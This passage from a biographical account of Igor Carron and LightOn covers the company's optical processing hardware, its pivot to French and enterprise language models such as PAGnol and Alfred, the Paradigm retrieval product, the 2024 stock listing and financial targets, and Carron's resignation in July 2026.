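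The optical results agreed well with digital ones. Hesslow and colleagues compared the OPU's speed with that of an NVIDIA P100 GPU. The GPU was faster at projections with fewer than about 12,000 inputs and outputs. Beyond that the OPU was faster, and above 70,000 the GPU ran out of memory. In the earlier tests by Ohana and colleagues, a P100 used more energy than the OPU at 18,000 dimensions and above, and more than ten times as much at 58,000.

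The comparison with the P100 favors the OPU. The P100 dates from 2016 and had 16 gigabytes of memory, and by 2021 NVIDIA was selling GPUs with five times as much. A GPU also doesn't have to hold the whole matrix at once, because it can generate the random numbers in blocks. It could also use structured random matrices, which Saade and colleagues had acknowledged in 2015 save both memory and computing time. Hesslow and colleagues preferred fully Gaussian matrices because they come with provable limits on the error. Some calculations need that guarantee, but many practical ones work without it.

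### Binary inputs, noisy outputs and a fixed matrix

Each micromirror is either on or off, so the OPU accepts only ones and zeros. Hesslow and colleagues wrote that users can split larger numbers into binary digits, project each digit separately and add the results with the appropriate weights. With this method, an 8-bit number takes eight passes instead of one. The method also requires a linear projection, which means using holography to recover Mx from the |Mx|² that the camera measures.

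The camera's output has 8 bits, or 256 levels. In *Signal processing after quadratic random sketching with optical units*, Delogne, Schellekens and colleagues (2023) found that noise could shift a reading by up to four levels, and that this limit held only if 20% to 80% of the inputs were switched on. In its FAQ, LightOn said that machine learning deals with noisy data anyway, and that low precision had repeatedly made no difference to the final result.

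Tests only partly support this. With 100,000 features, Ohana and colleagues found that accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points lower on the real device than in simulation. They attributed most of the loss to settings chosen to keep the calculation stable, and a small part to the camera. Delogne and colleagues, who included Daudet, classified MNIST digits with a deliberately simple method. Its accuracy was 82.1% on the original 784 pixels but only 75.0% on 3,200 optical outputs. They attributed part of the gap to noise.

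The fixed matrix is the most serious restriction, because training a neural network means changing its weights. Brossollet and colleagues responded that not every weight has to change, and proposed using OPUs alongside ordinary chips. One way to do this is direct feedback alignment. In standard training, the computer passes the network's error backwards through each layer in turn to work out how to adjust the weights. Direct feedback alignment instead multiplies the error by a fixed random matrix and sends the result straight to every layer. The OPU can do that multiplication while a GPU updates the weights. VentureBeat reported that in a test by LightOn's researchers, a network trained this way reached 95.8% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.6% for one trained on a GPU.

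### Why LightOn stopped selling the device

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and Daudet estimates that training it took 3 million GPU-hours. LightOn wondered whether its OPU could speed up such work. In March 2021, Carron called a combination of algorithms and hardware the "only pathway forward for computing large-scale AI". That December the company installed an OPU in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, as a pilot project for selected researchers.

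By then LightOn was already changing direction. According to its registration document, it decided to specialise in generative AI in 2020, while Daudet's slides date the "pivot" to 2021 and show the hardware continuing as internal research. The Appliance went on sale after 2020, so the decision did not immediately end the hardware business. It is unclear when LightOn leased its last OPU, but by October 2024 it was selling only its two generative AI products, Paradigm and Forge.

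Daudet says the company made the change because it found an immediate market for language models while learning to train them on GPUs. Technical limits probably contributed too, since the OPU could not replace the GPUs that these models required. In 2024 Ziao Wang, Kilian Müller and colleagues used optical feedback to train a language model with 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights), of which 400 million received the optical signal directly. The model learned, but Daudet describes its performance as modest and says the training was ten times slower than on a GPU. He still thinks the method has a chance of overtaking standard training on much larger models.

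## Language models, the stock market listing and his resignation

LightOn released PAGnol, its first French language model, in May 2021, while it was still offering its OPU to customers. LightOn and Inria, the French national institute for computer science, trained the model on conventional processors in the Jean Zay supercomputer.

### From PAGnol to Alfred

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. PAGnol had 1.5 billion parameters and was, according to LightOn, the largest model for French at the time. Lyra-fr followed in early 2022 with 10 billion. RITA, which LightOn developed that year with researchers at Oxford and Harvard Medical School, applied the same method to proteins and generated sequences of amino acids. LightOn also worked on the architecture and training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters built by more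 than 1,000 researchers. According to the French AI news site ActuIA, LightOn's work also included VLM-4, a suite of large language models, and Muse, a programming interface for tasks in languages such as French and German.

In July 2023 LightOn created Alfred, the model at the centre of its products, by refining Falcon 40B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the language model's parameters so that the second model scores its answers highly. A year later LightOn replaced Falcon with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, from the American company Meta.

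The change made Alfred much cheaper to run. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 40 billion parameters takes up 80 gigabytes, while one with 8 billion takes up 16. The servers that LightOn offered with Hewlett Packard Enterprise used NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and the larger model would fill the whole memory of one. Training a small model on more text can make up for some of the difference in size. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 25 per parameter for Falcon.

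LightOn says a dedicated team developed 12 language models, including Alfred, between 2020 and 2024. Carron had been an inventor and co-author in the optical work, but he contributed to the language models as chief executive. He was responsible for the change of direction and for finding the money and customers, so PAGnol and Alfred are not among his technical achievements.

### How Paradigm uses a client's documents

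Paradigm, which LightOn presented in February 2023, applies a language model to an organisation's own files. A model trained on public text has no information from a manufacturer's maintenance reports, and it can't process the whole archive every time someone asks a question. The November 2023 version of Alfred could process about 8,000 tokens at once. At LightOn's rate of two tokens per word, that is about 4,000 words, fewer than many single reports contain.

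Paradigm gets around this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a typical RAG system, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's, and pastes them into the prompt. The model then answers from those passages. Paradigm also displays the source in the original PDF, so an employee can check the answer.

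If the search misses the right passage, even an excellent model lacks the information it needs to answer. LightOn tuned Alfred to reply "I don't know" when it lacked an answer, which is better than inventing one but still leaves the employee without the document. Some of the company's later models are for reading and finding text rather than writing it. In December 2024 LightOn announced ModernBERT, which processes and classifies text. LightOnOCR-2, which extracts text from documents, followed in January 2026, according to the company releases listed by Euronext (2026), the stock exchange operator.

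Clients can use Paradigm in a cloud that LightOn provides, or install it in their own private cloud or on their own servers, with no internet connection if they prefer. The main reason to install it is confidentiality. Clients need to protect their documents and also their employees' questions and the answers they get, which show in detail what an organisation is working on. LightOn says it sees neither the questions nor the answers when Paradigm runs on a client's own servers, unless the client asks it to look into a quality problem. The aerospace manufacturer Safran first tried the hosted version on non-confidential research documents, and planned to move to its own servers in the third quarter of 2024.

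A local copy is also stable. The provider of a closed model can update it without asking, and prompts that worked last month may then give worse results. Paradigm's clients can refuse a new version of Alfred, go back to an old one, or switch to another model.

LightOn sells all this as sovereign AI, meaning AI whose data, models and infrastructure stay under the control of the user or the user's country. The claim is sound for the data, because once Alfred is running on a disconnected server in France, nobody abroad can read the questions or switch it off. It is harder to defend for the model, because Meta chose Llama 3's training data, and LightOn would need Meta or another developer for a successor unless it trained a new base model itself. LightOn also argues that a model's answers reflect the culture of its training data. This is a good argument for PAGnol and Lyra-fr, but it is awkward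 for LightOn because its main model came from California.

### Carron's case for specialised European AI

In *How Europe is shaping the contours of next-generation industrial AI*, Carron (2025) told readers of the newspaper *La Tribune* that he expected "vibe engineering" to follow "vibe coding", in which people with no technical skills build websites by describing them to an AI. Engineers already work with design software, simulators and materials databases, each with its own commands. If an AI operated these tools, he argued, an engineer could describe the goal in ordinary language and explore 10 or 100 designs in parallel instead of one or two.

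He argued that general-purpose models were not enough for this. They ran on clouds outside Europe and under foreign law, while much industrial data was too sensitive to leave the company. Without that data, they could give only generic answers. He proposed running specialised AI on local servers and using RAG to connect it to decades of technical reports, machine tolerances and supplier constraints. Europe has a great deal of such material because of its heavy industry, so he thought the apparent handicap of secrecy could become an advantage. He concluded that Europe had "everything to gain" by putting specialised AI ahead of large general models.

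Carron anticipated the objection that AI would replace engineers. He argued that it would shift their work from operating software to designing solutions, and that people would try bolder ideas when a prototype took hours instead of weeks. He accepted that designing an aircraft is nothing like designing a web page, because safety and reliability are at stake, but replied that private data would ground the AI's work. He also pointed to cheaper prototyping and a €20 billion European plan for computing centres in response to the concern that American and Chinese competitors had more money.

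The argument about confidentiality is convincing whatever the size of the model. The argument about specialisation is weaker, because RAG also works with general models, and Carron himself wrote that access to a company's data turns a general-purpose model into a specialist. Large models don't have to run on foreign clouds either. Anyone with enough GPUs can install an open one locally, as LightOn had done with Falcon and Llama. Carron's arguments still support keeping the data and the machines at home, and using the smallest model that does the job. He also had a commercial interest, because his company sold the kind of AI he recommended.

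A model can still give a wrong answer when it draws on real documents, for example by misreading a tolerance or combining two reports that describe different machines. Carron's reply about reliability therefore covers only errors that come from missing information. An engineer exploring 100 designs in parallel still has 100 sets of answers to check.

He listed "appropriate regulation" among Europe's strengths, along with supercomputers and industrial data, but did not say which rules he meant. The article mentions safety as a requirement of industrial design and does not discuss AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

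He did not discuss open release there, although the company mentions it in its statements. In February 2025, LightOn joined OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions and companies that aims to build open multilingual models with support from the European Commission (LightOn, 2025). The consortium's aims are not necessarily Carron's own views, though they fit his habit of pressing researchers on Nuit Blanche to publish their code.

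### A stock market listing with four subscription clients

LightOn listed its shares on Euronext Growth Paris, a market for smaller companies, on 26 November 2024 at an offer price of €10.35. The company was eight years old, but the business it was raising money for was much newer.

Most of LightOn's growth in 2023 came from Forge, tools and services with which clients build their own language models. One research institute used it to create a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Forge contracts could run to several million euros each, and they helped LightOn quadruple its revenue to almost €8 million. Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) were about €3.9 million. But a client that has built its model may not need another, so this income was hard to predict. LightOn decided to favour Paradigm licences, which were smaller but brought in money every year,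 and warned that revenue would fall in 2024.

It fell sharply, to €1.13 million, according to Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) H2 2025 earnings summary*. The key measure for the new plan was annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of subscription and licence contracts in force. ARR was €0.9 million from four clients at the end of July 2024.

LightOn said in its registration document that it was listing to speed up sales and expand abroad, first in Europe and the Middle East. It hoped to raise about €10 million and hire some 50 people by 2027. It planned to spend 60% of the net proceeds on sales, marketing and recruiting engineers, and the rest on technology. The company had enough cash for the next twelve months, but its four subscriptions couldn't fund these plans. It also had to list by the end of the year to receive €3 million that the investment firm Axon Partners Group had promised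 at a valuation of €50 million before the new money.

The registration document confirms the widely reported 2027 revenue target of about €40 million and adds targets of about 40% for EBITDA margin and about €35 million for ARR. Two thirds of the ARR was to come from Paradigm licences sold through partners such as Orange Business. Reaching €35 million would have taken more than 150 clients at the average value of the four existing contracts. LightOn presented these targets as objectives rather than forecasts and did not guarantee them.

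The first milestone was an ARR of about €6 million at the end of 2025. LightOn lowered it to between €3 and €4 million, the range given in its *Results for the six-month period ended 30 June 2025* (2025). In December LightOn (2025) lowered it again, to around €2 million, and explained that clients were delaying contracts because they couldn't get the necessary hardware. It also dropped its target of positive EBITDA and free cash flow for 2026, and expected to become profitable only at the end of that year.

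The explanation is plausible, since Paradigm needs GPUs wherever it runs, and a client that wants the software on its own premises has to find them first. It also exposes a weakness in the strategy Carron had defended in *La Tribune* three months earlier, because local servers protect an organisation from foreign clouds but leave it dependent on the supply of GPUs. Hardware may not be the only cause, though. LightOn first cut the target in September because of long sales cycles, according to Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) Q2 2026 TU earnings summary* (2026).

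Revenue for 2025 rose by 54% to €1.74 million, while the net loss grew from €4.8 million to €7.4 million. To reach €40 million in 2027, LightOn would have had to multiply its revenue by 23 in two years.

### From co-chief executive to sole chief executive

Carron's titles changed partly because the company's legal form did. A July 2024 copy of LightOn's *Livrer une GenAI inégalée aux entreprises* gives his title as *président*, the head of a simplified joint-stock company. LightOn had to become a public limited company with a board of directors before it could list, and in October 2024 he signed the registration document as *président directeur général*, the combined chairman and chief executive. The document's risks to investors include the concentration of executive and operational powers.

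In practice, Carron shared the leadership with Laurent Daudet for a time. Euronext's interview page *LightOn* introduced Daudet as co-chief executive around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. This arrangement ended on 1 September 2025, when Daudet gave up his operational roles but stayed on the board. LightOn (2025) now described Carron simply as chief executive, and he said he was pleased to keep relying on Daudet in the new structure. From then on, Carron was the only founder running the company day to day, since Sylvain Gigan and Florent Krzakala sat on the board without executive posts.

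The company was running short of money by the following spring, after its net cash fell from €11.9 million to €3.8 million during 2025. On 13 April 2026 LightOn (2026) announced a bond financing of up to €4 million from a group of investors led by Vester Finance, and said this would extend its cash until the end of 2027. Carron described a "significant flow of business opportunities". The company must have based its cash forecast on much higher sales or lower costs, because it lost €4 million in the first half of 2026.

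### The resignation of July 2026

Carron resigned as chairman, chief executive and director on 9 July 2026. LightOn (2026) gave no reason in its announcement, which quoted both of his successors but not Carron. The board split the roles of chair and chief executive. Jean-Philippe Baert, who had spent more than 30 years in business software at companies including Salesforce and GE Digital, became chief executive. Marie de Lauzon, an independent director since the listing and a former deputy chief executive of the server manufacturer 2CRSi, became chair.

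De Lauzon paid tribute to Carron's "decisive contribution to LightOn's development in the AI market". She then said the priorities were to improve commercial execution and turn the technology into recurring revenue faster. New chairs often say such things, and although she may have been criticising the previous management, her statement does not establish why Carron left. LightOn no longer lists him among its managers and directors. The three other founders are still on the board.

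The half-year figures came out on 28 July, nearly three weeks after the resignation. Revenue was €1.1 million, 51% more than a year earlier. ARR was €1.9 million, the same as in December, because new contracts had only made up for those that expired. The 51% increase is measured against a weak first half of 2025. Revenue in the second half of 2025, calculated by subtracting the first half from the annual total, was about €1.03 million, so revenue had grown by only about 4% in six months.

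LightOn now expected its cash to last until the end of 2026 instead of the end of 2027. The next day its shares were down about 23% at €4.06, about 61% below the offer price. The company attributed slow sales to a shortage of GPUs, clients' budget decisions and tensions in the Middle East, according to a Zonebourse news item reproduced in a forum post, *LightOn : perspectives de trésorerie* (LV62870, 2026). On 23 September LightOn renewed its bond financing with the same partners, for up to €4 million, and said this would make its cash last longer.

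The full results, published six days later, showed that gross margin had risen from 15% to 28% of revenue, according to ABC Bourse's *LightOn présente une hausse de son chiffre d'affaires au premier semestre 2026* (2026). After spending the summer reviewing the company's products and customers, Baert decided to concentrate sales on search, the part of Paradigm that finds the right passage before a model writes anything. In October LightOn launched LightOn Suite, a platform for building AI applications on company data. It was available immediately through the French cloud provider Scaleway, where clients can use it without buying their own GPUs.
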